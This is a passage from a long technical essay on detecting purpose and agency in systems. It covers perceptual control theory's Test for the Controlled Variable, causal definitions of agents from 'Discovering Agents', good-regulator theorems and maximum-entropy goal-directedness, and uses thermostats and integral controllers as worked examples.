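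Anchored expectations are harder to separate from good policy, because good policy may produce them. People probably expect low inflation because they trust the central bank to respond if it rises. Hazell and colleagues trace long-run expectations to beliefs about how the central bank will behave, and they doubt that half a century of data from one country can show why expectations sometimes stay stable and sometimes shift. If the Fed announced that it would no longer respond to inflation, expectations might move quickly, but we can't estimate how far using data from years when everyone expected it to respond.

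## Finding a purpose by disturbing what should move

Economists can't push an economy off course to see whether the central bank pushes back, but psychologists can run this kind of test on a person in a laboratory. This lets them treat a missing effect as evidence. If something should have moved a variable and didn't, perhaps someone is holding it still on purpose. Most observers draw the opposite conclusion. In Slime Mold Time Mold's example of the hilly road, someone who sees that the car's speed never changes decides that speed can't be important, when it is the one thing the driver is trying to control.

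### Purpose as negative feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed defining purpose by what a system does, whatever it is made of. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces their paper to wartime work on a device for predicting where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls behaviour active if the object supplies the energy for it, unlike a stone that someone throws. Active behaviour is purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed towards a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation to something else. A torpedo that steers towards its target is purposeful, but a clock isn't, because its movement has no final condition. The torpedo steers by negative feedback, meaning that the remaining error guides its movement. Because it responds to its present error, its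 purpose doesn't require the future collision to cause the earlier steering.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel later described goal-directed systems by their plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic if it can reach the same goal by different routes or from different starting points. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances to stay on course. A pendulum also returns to rest after a push, so to exclude such cases Nagel added that the variables involved must be able to vary independently. A furnace could burn at any rate in any weather, so a match between burn rate and weather needs explaining. In a pendulum, the displacement fixes the force that pulls it back, so the two cannot vary independently.

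These criteria help you decide whether a system is pursuing a goal you already have in mind, but they don't provide a way to find a goal you don't know.

### The Test for the Controlled Variable

William Powers developed a method for this. He founded perceptual control theory, which holds that organisms act to control what they perceive. The steps below follow the psychologist Philip Runkel's book *Casting Nets and Testing Specimens*, with the heated house as the example.

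1. Guess which variable the system controls. Suppose you choose the temperature of the hall, which is now 20 degrees.
2. Predict what a disturbance would do if nothing controlled the variable, then apply it. A portable heater should warm the hall by 3 degrees.
3. Compare the prediction with what happens. If the hall warms by 3 degrees, your guess was wrong. If it warms by 0.1 degrees, something may be opposing the heater.
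4. Look for the output that opposes it. In this case, the furnace burns less oil.
5. Find out how the system senses the variable, block the sensor and repeat the experiment. With the thermostat sealed in an insulated box, the hall should warm by the full 3 degrees. Fixing the furnace at its present output should have the same effect.
6. If the results don't fit, revise the guess and start again.

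A guess can pass several steps and still be slightly wrong, such as the guess that a thermostat controls the temperature of the hall. If you tape an ice pack to the thermostat, the furnace keeps heating the hall, well above 20 degrees, until the sensor is back near 20. The thermostat therefore controls the temperature at its sensor, which normally matches that of the hall.

Powers also devised a measure of how well a system controls a variable, called the stability factor:

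S = 1 − √(expected variance / observed variance)

The expected variance is the sum of the variances that the output and the disturbance would each produce alone, which is the variance we would see if they moved the variable independently. Suppose a person uses a lever to hold a cursor still. The disturbance alone would give the cursor's position a variance of 100, and the person's hand alone would give it 96, so the expected variance is 196. If the observed variance is only 4, the ratio is 49 and S = 1 − √49 = −6. If the person ignored the cursor, the observed variance would be about 196 and S would be about zero. A positive S means that the output adds to the effect of the disturbance.

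### Tracking experiments

Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, asked practised subjects to keep a cursor level with a row of dots. The cursor's position was the sum of the lever's position and a slowly varying random disturbance that the subjects couldn't see. In runs of about a minute, they typically kept the cursor within about 2% of its full range.

The correlation between hand and disturbance was usually above 0.99 in absolute value, while the cursor's correlation with either of them was usually below 0.1. Kennaway's simulated loop showed the same pattern. The subjects could learn about the disturbance only from the cursor, but Powers pointed out that researchers running a standard psychology experiment would dismiss the cursor as having no influence on the subjects' behaviour.

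He then changed how strongly the lever moved the cursor at different points in its range. Most people didn't notice and controlled the cursor as well as before, because their hands compensated. A graph of hand position against the disturbance showed the inverse of the lever's new response. A psychologist who treated the disturbance as a stimulus and the hand movement as a response would therefore have measured the lever instead of the person. Engineers have the reverse problem when they regress the controlled variable on the output in a closed loop and measure the controller instead of the plant.

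*DEMO1* (Powers, 1990), a guide to a set of computer demonstrations, describes a simpler version in which, if you double the lever's effect, the hand moves half as much and the cursor stays where it was. In another demonstration, a person uses a lever to hold the end of a simulated string in place while the pulleys it runs over wander up and down. People do this just as well when cardboard hides the pulleys, so they aren't watching the disturbances and calculating how to offset them.

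The same movements can also serve different purposes. In a 1987 demonstration, a joystick controlled a dot on a screen through a complicated rule. One person used it to draw two squares and a triangle, but their hand moved in a rough circle each time. Someone watching only the hand could not have told what the person was drawing.

### Identifying which object a person controls

In another of the 1978 experiments, one lever moved four cursors by equal amounts, two in each direction, and each cursor had its own disturbance. The subject chose one to hold still. S was typically between −4 and −9 for the chosen cursor. For the others it was between −1 and +1 in short runs and close to zero in ten-minute runs. The subject lost control of the chosen cursor when it was covered with a strip of cardboard, while covering the others had no effect.

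Powers translated these scores into odds of between thousands and billions to one against chance. That isn't justified, because the odds also depend on the amount of data, and S measures only how much smaller the spread is than expected. A disturbance as slow as his provides only about two dozen independent observations a minute. The cardboard is better evidence, because it shows that control depends on seeing that particular cursor.

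*DEMO1* includes a program that can identify the chosen cursor without any record of the disturbances. The lever moves all three cursors in the same way, and the program picks the one least correlated with the hand. Powers reports that the program is always right when the person holds a cursor still. If the variances were those in the earlier example and the hand had zero correlation with the chosen cursor, the hand's correlation with each of the other two would be 0.70.

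A causal discovery algorithm would delete the line between the hand and the cursor the person was controlling, and keep the lines to the two they were ignoring. Powers's program can treat the missing correlation as a sign of control because he had already connected the lever to all three cursors. If he had added a fourth cursor that the lever didn't move, its correlation with the hand would also have been about zero, and the program could have picked it by mistake. The program also picks a cursor when someone moves the lever aimlessly, so it can show which cursor a person is controlling but not whether they are controlling one at all.

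In a 1982 experiment by the psychologist Richard Marken, two people each chose one of two lines and moved it back and forth as they liked, using keys that moved both lines. Each did this in ten one-minute trials. The table gives the average correlation between each line and its disturbance.

| Participant | Chosen line | Other line |
|---|---|---|
| RM | −0.05 | 0.36 |
| LH | 0.09 | 0.34 |

The chosen line had the weaker correlation in all 20 trials. Guessing would achieve this about once in a million attempts. But the gap was sometimes as small as 0.03, so a single trial could easily have gone wrong.

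A controlled variable can also be a relationship between objects. In 1986, Marken asked six adults to keep three lines evenly spaced, about two centimetres apart, while all three drifted. They could move only two, one with each hand. The average S was about −11 for the gaps between lines but only about −1 for the positions of the two lines they could move. Marken also built a computer model in which one control system adjusted the references of lower ones. Given the same disturbances, the model's line positions and hand movements correlated with the participants' at 0.98 to 0.99 on average.

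The method is less convincing for more abstract variables. In experiments by Richard Robertson and colleagues, 35 students each chose the adjective that described them best, and a fellow student then told them it didn't. Thirty-two objected, one didn't, and two replies were unclear. *Casting Nets and Testing Specimens* presents this as evidence that people control their self-image, and says a control group would be of no use. But people also object to mistakes that have nothing to do with their self-image, such as the wrong day of the week. To rule out this explanation, the researchers could have had the fellow student contradict some facts of that kind.

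### How the test can go wrong

S alone can be badly misleading. In each row of this table, the disturbance on its own would give the variable a variance of 100.

| Variable | Expected variance | Observed variance | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor that a person holds still | 196 | 4 | −6 |
| Object on a stiff spring | 100 | 1 | −9 |
| Nailed-down object | 100 | 0 | −∞ |
| Cursor that perfectly follows a varied pattern the person has in mind | 300 | 100 | −0.73 |
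| Room temperature, when disturbances are too fast for the thermostat | 452 | 521 | +0.07 |

Comparing predicted with observed movement can't distinguish control from rigidity. On this measure, the spring scores better than the person, and the nail gets the best possible score. A ball in a steep bowl would do as well as the spring.

Looking for an opposing output doesn't always help. Powers imagines a tree whose branches stay still in the wind because invisible wires hold them. The pull of the wires balances the wind, as a person's hand balances the disturbance, and cutting the wires would free the branches. But the wires have no sensor that you could block while leaving them in place, and neither does the nail or the bowl. Searching for a sensor therefore rules out all three. Cutting off the energy supply is another check, because it disables a thermostat but not a ball in a bowl.

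A disturbance may also fail to reach the variable. If someone has closed the door between the portable heater and the hall, the hall stays at 20 degrees whether or not the thermostat is working. Checking the output should reveal the mistake, because the furnace burns as much oil as before. Blocking the sensor should also reveal it, because the hall still doesn't warm up. The safest approach is to apply the disturbance once with the controller disconnected, to confirm that it has the predicted effect.

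The test can also miss real control. The last row of the table uses the room from the engineering section, with its controller at the higher gain and disturbances that repeat every half hour. The controller amplifies these disturbances instead of suppressing them, so the room seems uncontrolled. If they repeated daily, S would be about −130. A disturbance too strong for the furnace to offset can hide the control too.

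Some systems act only near a limit. A heating system set to prevent frost does nothing as a house cools from 18 degrees to 10, but keeps it from falling below 5. *Casting Nets and Testing Specimens* similarly says that people's standards "lie quiescent" until something disturbs them. A weak disturbance may never reach the limit, and a strong one may overwhelm the system. Investigators therefore need to try several strengths and speeds, in both directions, before they reject a guess about the system's purpose.

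If the reference moves, the controlled variable moves with it. The person in the fourth row has perfect control, but S is only −0.73, within the range Powers found for cursors people were ignoring. The remedy is to measure the variable's correlation with the disturbance, as Marken did with the two lines. That correlation is zero in this row.

A nearly correct guess can also produce a weak score. In Marken's experiment with three lines, someone who tested only the lines' positions would have found an S of about −1 and might have given up. Testing the gaps as well would have shown what people were controlling.

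Some candidate variables are harder to separate. A person who keeps a cursor level with a target beside it may be controlling the vertical distance between them or the angle of the line that joins them, and both are zero at the same moment. Marken (2014), in *Doing Research on Purpose*, recommends computer simulations when experiments alone can't identify the variable. An investigator can simulate control of the distance and control of the angle, then see which simulation better matches the person's hand movements when the target is further to the side.

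### Does passing the test show agency?

The founders of cybernetics held that a system that passes the test has a purpose in the full sense. Rosenblueth and colleagues treat purposeful behaviour as the same kind of thing in machines and animals, and say that nobody had yet found a qualitative difference that would require separate methods of study. Marken likewise regards purposeful behaviour and control as the same phenomenon, since both produce an intended result despite unpredictable disturbances.

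Powers distinguishes people from thermostats by where the reference comes from. The owner of a house sets the thermostat's dial, but an experimenter can only ask a subject to adopt a reference. Powers's subjects could choose which cursor to control and where to hold it. This difference is important, but an internal reference isn't enough for agency. The reference for body temperature is also internal, and a fever raises it without the person choosing to.

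Critics can object that the test is too easy. In Blom and Mooij's model of a viral infection, the immune response keeps returning the number of infected cells to 2.5 units. The response depends on a signal from those cells, and blocking that signal would make infections rise. The system therefore passes every step, but it would be odd to say that the body's purpose is to have 2.5 units of infected cells. A defender of the cybernetic view could accept this and say that "purpose" means only a reference. The word would then no longer distinguish what a system is for, or what it wants, from the level at which it happens to settle.

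Some purposeful behaviour also fails the test. Rosenblueth and colleagues mention that a snake may strike at a frog too fast for its eyes to guide the movement. If the frog moves during the strike, the snake doesn't correct its aim, so an investigator would find no control at that stage. In 1959, the philosopher Israel Scheffler described a cat that waits at a mouse hole with no mouse inside. This is a problem for defining purpose as reaching some relation to another object, because there is no mouse for the cat to reach. Powers could reply that the cat's reference is inside the cat, but an investigator would still find no steady variable, because the cat never gets what it is waiting for.

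Passing the test is therefore good evidence of feedback control and helps to identify the controlled variable. It is weaker evidence of agency, because simple controllers share much of the flexibility that makes people look purposeful. If you fit a furnace twice as powerful, a thermostat with integral control still holds the house at 20 degrees by running the furnace at half its previous setting. People likewise halved their hand movements when Powers doubled the lever's effect.

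In a harder experiment, Powers made the lever work backwards near the middle of its range. A few people complained that it was broken, but they learned to skip quickly over that part and control the cursor from either side. A computer simulation with a fixed rule did the same, so this behavior doesn't require an understanding of the lever.

A lever that worked backwards throughout its range would better distinguish a person from a thermostat. People can learn to reverse their movements, but a thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a furnace would keep cooling a cold room. Some definitions of agency therefore require a system to change its policy when the effects of its actions change.

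## Causal tests of agency applied to a thermostat

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. A firm is an agent because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. Unlike maximum entropy goal-directedness and other measures of how well a goal predicts behaviour, this definition depends on what the system would do in circumstances that may never arise.

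### The mouse and the cheese

The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right (A), but the floor is icy. It ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. Its final position is X. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise, and U is 1 if the mouse gets it and 0 if not. The causal graph is A → X → U.

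Each of these variables also has a mechanism variable, which stands for the rule by which it depends on its causes. The mechanism of X is p, the mechanism of U is q, and the mechanism of A is the mouse's policy. Causal models usually have no arrows between mechanisms. The law relating altitude to air temperature, for example, doesn't change when a country has more mountains. Kenton and colleagues allow such arrows, because an agent's policy does depend on how the rest of the world works:

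| Chance of ending up on the chosen side (p) | Chance that the cheese is on the right (q) | Best choice | Chance of getting the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | Right | 70% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | Left | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | Left | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | Right | 70% |

The mouse's best choice changes with p and q, but its success rate stays the same, so someone who recorded only how often it got the cheese might conclude that neither the ice nor the cheese's position mattered.

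Changing a mechanism is different from changing a single outcome. Suppose the mouse plays many rounds and learns from earlier ones. To change q, you put the cheese on the left in most rounds and wait for the mouse to adapt. If you move the cheese only once, after the mouse has finished learning, the mouse has no chance to respond. Measuring the mouse's policy also takes many rounds.

To find the arrows, Kenton and colleagues take two variables at a time and hold all the others fixed, including the other mechanisms. They change the first variable and check whether the distribution of the second changes. If it does for at least one choice of the fixed values, they draw an arrow from the first to the second. The mouse example has six variables, so there are 30 ordered pairs to test. They find arrows from both p and q to the mouse's policy.

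The next step is to separate what the mouse wants from what it merely uses. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow from the mechanism of one variable, W, to the mechanism of another, V, "terminal" if it meets two conditions:

1. The mechanism of V still responds when W no longer affects anything else.
2. The mechanism of V stops responding when V no longer affects anything else.

The arrow from q to the policy is terminal. The first condition holds automatically because getting the cheese affects nothing else in the model. The second holds because a mouse whose choices didn't affect its position would have no reason to adapt to where the cheese was. The arrow from p to the policy fails the first condition, because the mouse would ignore the ice if its own position didn't affect whether it got the cheese.

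A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow points into its mechanism, and a goal if one leads out of its mechanism. The mouse's choice is therefore a decision, getting the cheese is its goal, and the mouse's position is neither.

### What the correctness theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies every decision, every goal and the agent each belongs to, under five assumptions:

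1. If you connect each decision to the goals of the same agent that it affects, every connected group belongs to a single agent and contains at least one decision and one goal.
2. Agents choose the best available policy in every situation, whatever the investigator does to the mechanisms.
3. An agent that has several equally good policies always chooses between them in the same order, so it never switches for no reason.
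4. Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows pointing into them.
5. The investigator can make any variable depend on its causes in any way, as long as no chance is involved.

The first assumption fails if a person and a robot share a goal, and the procedure then treats them as one agent. The second and fifth are very demanding. Detecting a decision only requires that the model include the goal or something on the way to it, and that the investigator be able to make a change that alters the best policy and that the agent can respond to. Under these weaker conditions, the procedure may also pick out things that aren't decisions.

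The theorem assumes a system made up of rational agents and shows that the procedure will find them. It doesn't show that everything the procedure finds is an agent; the fourth assumption excludes mechanisms that adapt in the right way but belong to no agent. Anyone who doubts that adaptation is enough for agency is disputing the definition of agency, and the theorem can't settle that dispute.

### Why the search doesn't need faithfulness

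Holding the other variables fixed reveals effects that don't show up in ordinary data, such as the pill's direct effect on thrombosis, or one coin's effect on the bell in Zhang and Spirtes's example. In the heated house, you hold the weather fixed and set the furnace's output yourself, first to 10 degrees and then to 15. The room gets 5 degrees warmer because the thermostat no longer controls the furnace and can't compensate. Kenton and colleagues state that the search also works when the graph has cycles.

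They call their graphs faithful "by construction", meaning only that every arrow represents a real dependence in the equations. The pill graph meets that requirement, but its data still violate faithfulness when the two effects cancel. This doesn't harm the search, because it never uses a missing correlation in passive data to rule out an arrow.

The search can detect a direct effect only if the effect changes the distribution of its target. Suppose that X and Y are each +1 or −1, and an unrecorded fair coin decides whether Y equals X or −X. Changing X then leaves Y equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the search misses the arrow. This exception is much narrower than those faithfulness has to rule out, and neither path cancellation nor feedback creates it. But testing every pair is slow, and Kenton and colleagues suggest using faster discovery algorithms instead. Any that relied on independence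 tests would bring back the original problem.

The experiments are still difficult because, as Kennaway warned, a controller opposes attempts to set the variable it controls. To test for the arrow from the indoor temperature to the furnace, you would need a cooler strong enough to hold the room at, say, 15 degrees with the furnace at full power. A weaker cooler would only add another disturbance. It is easier to put the thermostat in a box that you keep at 15 degrees, although that fixes the temperature at the sensor, not in the room.

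The method also requires the graph of ordinary variables to have no cycles, although the mechanisms may form them. A model of a furnace and a room therefore needs separate copies of the furnace and room variables for each moment. Kenton and colleagues do this for a learning algorithm that repeatedly chooses between options and receives rewards. Its policy in the second round depends on what happened in the first. When they remove the first round's outcomes and merge the two copies of each mechanism, they are left with an arrow from the reward's mechanism to the policy. In a thermostat, the same rule sets the output at every moment, so the copies of the output can share one mechanism.

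### A heat pump wired backwards

Kenton and colleagues discuss the thermostat only in words, so the equations and numbers below are not theirs. Suppose an integral controller runs a heat pump, which can either warm or cool a house:

dO/dt = k(R − P)

P = bO + D

Here b is the number of degrees by which each unit of output warms the house. In steady weather, these equations give dP/dt = bk(R − P), so for any positive b the error shrinks to zero and the output settles at (R − D)/b. If R is 20 and D is 5, the output settles at 15 when b is 1 and at 7.5 when b is 2. The controller follows the same rule in both cases, even though its output adjusts to the stronger heat pump.

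If an electrician wires the heat pump backwards, b becomes −1. When the house is cold, the controller raises its output, which now cools the house further. With a gain of 0.1 per minute, an error of a hundredth of a degree grows to 4 degrees within an hour, and it keeps growing until the heat pump reaches its limit.

A slightly better controller would also estimate the sign of b:

dO/dt = sk(R − P)

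It could do this by briefly raising its output from time to time and checking whether the house gets warmer or colder. It sets s to 1 if the house gets warmer and to −1 if the house gets colder. After the rewiring, s changes to −1, and the house returns to 20 degrees.

| Effect of one unit of output (b) | Ordinary controller: settled output | Ordinary controller: response to cold | Sign-estimating controller: settled output | Sign-estimating controller: response to cold |
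|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | Raises output | 15 | Raises output |
| 2 | 7.5 | Raises output | 7.5 | Raises output |
| −1 | None, because it runs away | Raises output | −15 | Lowers output |

Only the sign-estimating controller changes its rule when its actions have a different effect, so only it counts as an agent under the definition. Its goal is the indoor temperature. If you unplugged the heat pump, the controller's trials would have no effect. Provided that it then left s unchanged, its rule would no longer depend on anything about the house, so the arrow into its rule is terminal.

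Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) reach the same conclusion by a different argument in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They note that anything counts as an agent if you give it a goal whose value never changes, because every policy is then equally good. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its rule differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. The ordinary controller's rule is the same in every row, so it does not meet this condition.

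An investigator can't distinguish an agent from a simple controller here by looking at the temperature record. The house settles at 20 degrees in every row, except when the ordinary controller runs away. With the sign-estimating controller, the rewiring would show up only as a short disruption. The output record isn't enough either, because both controllers change their output when b rises from 1 to 2. The investigator has to look at the policy, meaning how the output responds to an error.

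Closed-loop data are useful for this because, without an outside signal, they tend to reveal the controller instead of the plant. If you plot the output's rate of change against the error, the slope for the sign-estimating controller is k before the rewiring and −k afterwards. This works only because control is imperfect, since there would be no slope to measure if the error were always zero.

An analyst who doesn't separate the moments in time can wrongly conclude that an ordinary thermostat has an adaptive policy. Suppose the records contain only one average output per day, and the model has no arrow from earlier temperatures to the output. The output's mechanism is then just its distribution, which changes with the weather and with b, as an adaptive policy might. The analyst can catch the mistake by testing the second condition for a terminal arrow. If you unplug the heat pump, the thermostat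 still calls for more heat in cold weather, although its output no longer affects the temperature.

### Thermostats, designers and frozen policies

Kenton and colleagues conclude that an existing thermostat isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if its heater began to cool the room. It therefore fails this test, although it passes the Test for the Controlled Variable. However, its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent.

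They treat reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error, the same way. The training process counts as an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment. The trained policy generally doesn't count as one once its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are frozen. They think this shows that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

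Including the designers makes it very easy to qualify as an agent. A doorstop's designer would also have chosen a different shape if doors worked differently, so a doorstop and its designer would together count as an agent, even though all of the adaptation comes from the designer. It also matters who knows about a change. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the theory to changes that some agents can see before choosing their policies and others can't. For example, the designers might know that the heater now cools, while the homeowner doesn't.

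The test's result also depends on which variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the model, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. If you leave out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if you leave out whether the readings are correct, the thermometer becomes the goal. They find each of these descriptions reasonable.

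This makes the conclusion about frozen policies doubtful for large language models, which can adapt to new information in their context (the text they are currently processing) without changing their weights. If a model playing a computer game discovers that the controls are reversed and starts pressing left to go right, it is unclear whether its policy has changed.

The sign-estimating controller raises the same difficulty, because its program never changes and only the stored value of s does. If s is part of the rule, the rule changes when someone rewires the heat pump. If s is an input to a fixed program, the rule stays the same and the controller isn't an agent.

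Whether the language model's policy adapts depends on what counts as a round. If the whole game is one round, the model applies a fixed function to everything it has seen, and its policy never adapts. If each move is a round, you can reverse the controls from the start, give the model time to notice, and check whether its later moves are different. The second description seems better because a training process is also a fixed program that changes some stored numbers, and Kenton and colleagues count it as an agent because those numbers change how it acts. A model whose accumulated context changes how it acts should also count. The frozen-policy verdict then applies to systems that can't detect or remember a change in what their actions do.

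Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, explicitly allow this kind of adaptation. They study agents that adjust without retraining, and represent each one as a fixed policy whose inputs include a description of the change. Their experiments use small artificial decision problems, so they don't show how well any language model adapts.

### Does a good regulator need a model?

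To change its policy appropriately, a system needs some information about what its actions do. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and Everitt object that the theorem shows only that some optimal regulator has a fixed response to each state of the system, and that response could be the same in every state.

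They prove a more informative result about agents that make nearly the best decisions after any of a large set of changes to their environment. Someone who knew all of such an agent's policies could reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects its goal. The error in the model shrinks to zero as the decisions approach the best possible. The exceptions to the theorem, like the exceptions to faithfulness, have measure zero. In one exception, a variable affects the outcome's spread but not its average, so an agent that cares only about the average can ignore that variable.

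The theorem doesn't cover thermostats, because it assumes that the agent's decision has no effect on the environment, and a thermostat's output heats the room. It does apply to a doctor assessing patients' risk, for example. Richens and Everitt expect that they could remove this assumption. Feedback may make that harder than they suggest, because a regulator can correct an error without information about what caused it. Within the heat pump's limits, the ordinary integral controller copes with any steady weather and any positive b using a single rule, which relies only on more output producing more warmth. A controller that must cope with either sign of b has to learn one causal fact, whether more output warms or cools the room.

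Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do cover agents that act on their environment. They consider agents that can pursue many different goals, each consisting of up to n steps in a row. Let P* be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. If the agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, its policy reveals P* with an error of at most

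√(2P*(1 − P*)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P* is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for n = 101. For n = 2, the upper limit is 0.75, which is uninformative.

The proof uses bets in which the agent chooses, for example, between making an action succeed at most k times in 100 attempts and making it succeed more than k times. If each attempt has a 70% chance of success, a good agent switches its choice when k is close to 70, so we can infer the probability from where it switches. This shows that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

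Richens and colleagues also prove that agents concerned only with the next state need no such model. A thermostat's goal takes longer to reach, since a house warms slowly, but the thermostat has only one kind of goal. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows why that matters with an agent that moves left or right along a row of five positions, where each move may fail. If its goal is to reach the middle eventually, which resembles returning a house to 20 degrees, it can keep trying until it succeeds, whatever the odds of each move. If it must reach either end and then get from there to the middle in a single move, the best direction depends on which kind of move is more reliable.

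*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends these results to agents that do well on average rather than on every goal, and proves that agents with incomplete information need memory. An integral controller's accumulated error is a memory of this kind. It lets the controller supply more heat in cold weather than in mild weather, even though the house is at 20 degrees in both.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) argue in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that whether to call this a model depends partly on the observer. They call a system a good regulator if, from some starting states, it keeps things within an acceptable range forever. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a system as having beliefs about its environment that it updates consistently as new information arrives. In each internal state, the system "believes" that the environment is in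 one of the states that can accompany that internal state during successful regulation.

These beliefs can be trivial. A doorstop regulates a door, but it has only one internal state, so its supposed belief never changes. The integral controller's supposed belief changes with its output. Suppose b is 1 and the acceptable range is 19 to 25 degrees, the range Virgo and colleagues use for a thermostat. In steady weather, an observer can interpret an output of 15 as the belief that the unheated house would be between 4 and 10 degrees. If b were 2, the same output would mean between −11 and −5 degrees. An observer therefore has to know how strong the heat pump is to infer anything about the weather from the controller's memory.

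## Measures that ask how well a goal predicts behaviour

In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view, a system has goals to the extent that assuming them helps to predict its behaviour. He called treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires the intentional stance. You can also predict a system from its physical make-up, which he called the physical stance. Saying that a doorstop has beliefs is harmless, but it doesn't help anyone predict what the doorstop will do. An ordinary thermostat, however, might have a goal by this test, even though its rule never changes.

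### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a system either as a device, which follows a rule from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which pursues a goal more or less competently. They give the two kinds of description equal prior probability, then calculate how probable each makes the observed behaviour.

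One test compared the agent and device descriptions of a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to one balloon, its moves were about 940 times as probable under the agent description as under the device description. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, its moves were hundreds of millions of times as probable under the device description.

The calculation also classified a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall as a device. The only goals it included were reaching the four balloons, so it did not test the goal of avoiding walls, which Orseau and colleagues admit it is tempting to attribute to the triangle.

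They discuss the thermostat without running the calculation on it. They put it on the "knife edge", because "start heating if the room is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room close to the set temperature".

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score how goal-directed a system is instead of choosing between two labels. You assume that the system is trying to maximise some quantity U, its utility, and use that assumption to predict its actions. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better your predictions are than random guessing.

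A system can pursue a goal badly, so they don't assume that it always picks the best action. For each average utility the system could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and how well it does. For a single decision, these policies all have the same form:

probability of action a in situation s = exp(β × E[U | a, s]) / (sum of the same expression over all actions)

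E[U | a, s] is the average utility of taking action a in situation s, and β is how strongly the system favours better actions. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action. The score uses whichever β predicts best:

score = maximum over β of the average of [log(predicted probability of the action taken) − log(1/number of actions)]

The logarithms are natural, and if there are several decisions, you add up their contributions.

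In the paper's example, a mouse sees whether cheese is on its left or right, with equal chances, and then moves left or right. Its utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose it gets the cheese 80% of the time. The best β is then log 2, so the two exponentials are 2 and ½, and the predicted probability of the correct move is 2/2.5 = 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is −0.50. Guessing at random would give log ½ = −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

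Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, because halving β then gives the same predictions. β can also be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues suggest putting a minus sign on the score of any system that does worse than chance, if you want to tell the two mice apart.

They also prove that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. If no path in the causal graph leads from the action to the utility, every action has the same expected utility. Every value of β then predicts random behaviour, so none predicts the system's actions better than guessing.

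### When nobody knows the goal

If you don't know what goal a system has, you can calculate the score for every goal in some class and take the highest. For example, if you suspect that the mouse cares about the cheese but don't know in what way, you only have to check whether it prefers getting the cheese, prefers not getting it, or is indifferent.

For larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues use a neural network to search for the goal that best predicts an agent's behaviour. They tested this on CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid where an agent must reach a goal in the top right corner without falling off a cliff along the top row. A wind sometimes blows the agent up one square. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored the best policy for each goal size.

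| Number of goal squares | Score for the actual goal | Score for the best goal the search found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The scores in the last column stay high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a goal made up of only those squares predicts its moves better. The search can miss the best goal, as it seems to have done in the first row, so it gives only a lower limit on the best score.

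Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour could help find a reference value. If a thermostat holds a house at 20 degrees, the goal "between 10 and 30 degrees" predicts its behaviour poorly, because many other policies would achieve that too. The goal "close to 20 degrees" should score higher.

In another experiment, the agent acted at random some of the time. As the share of random actions rose from 10% to 90%, the score for the actual goal fell from 2.4 to 0.008. A perfect policy scores 37.8, so a score of 2.4 with only 10% random actions is surprisingly low. This is probably because the formula is based on the assumption that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, while random actions are just as common at the edge of a cliff as elsewhere.

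### A regulator in a draught

The following example has the same structure as MacDermott and colleagues' mouse example, but is not theirs. A fair coin flip determines whether a room gets a cold draught or a hot one. A regulator detects which and either heats or cools the room. Heating against a cold draught, or cooling against a hot one, keeps the temperature at the target, R. The wrong choice pushes it away from R. Someone records only whether the temperature is at R, and the utility is 1 if it is and 0 if not.

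In the true graph, the draught affects the action, and both affect the temperature. A perfect regulator scores log 2 = 0.69. One that makes the wrong choice 10% of the time scores

0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1 + log 2 = 0.37

Now suppose an analyst has to learn the graph by watching.

| | Perfect regulator | Regulator that errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
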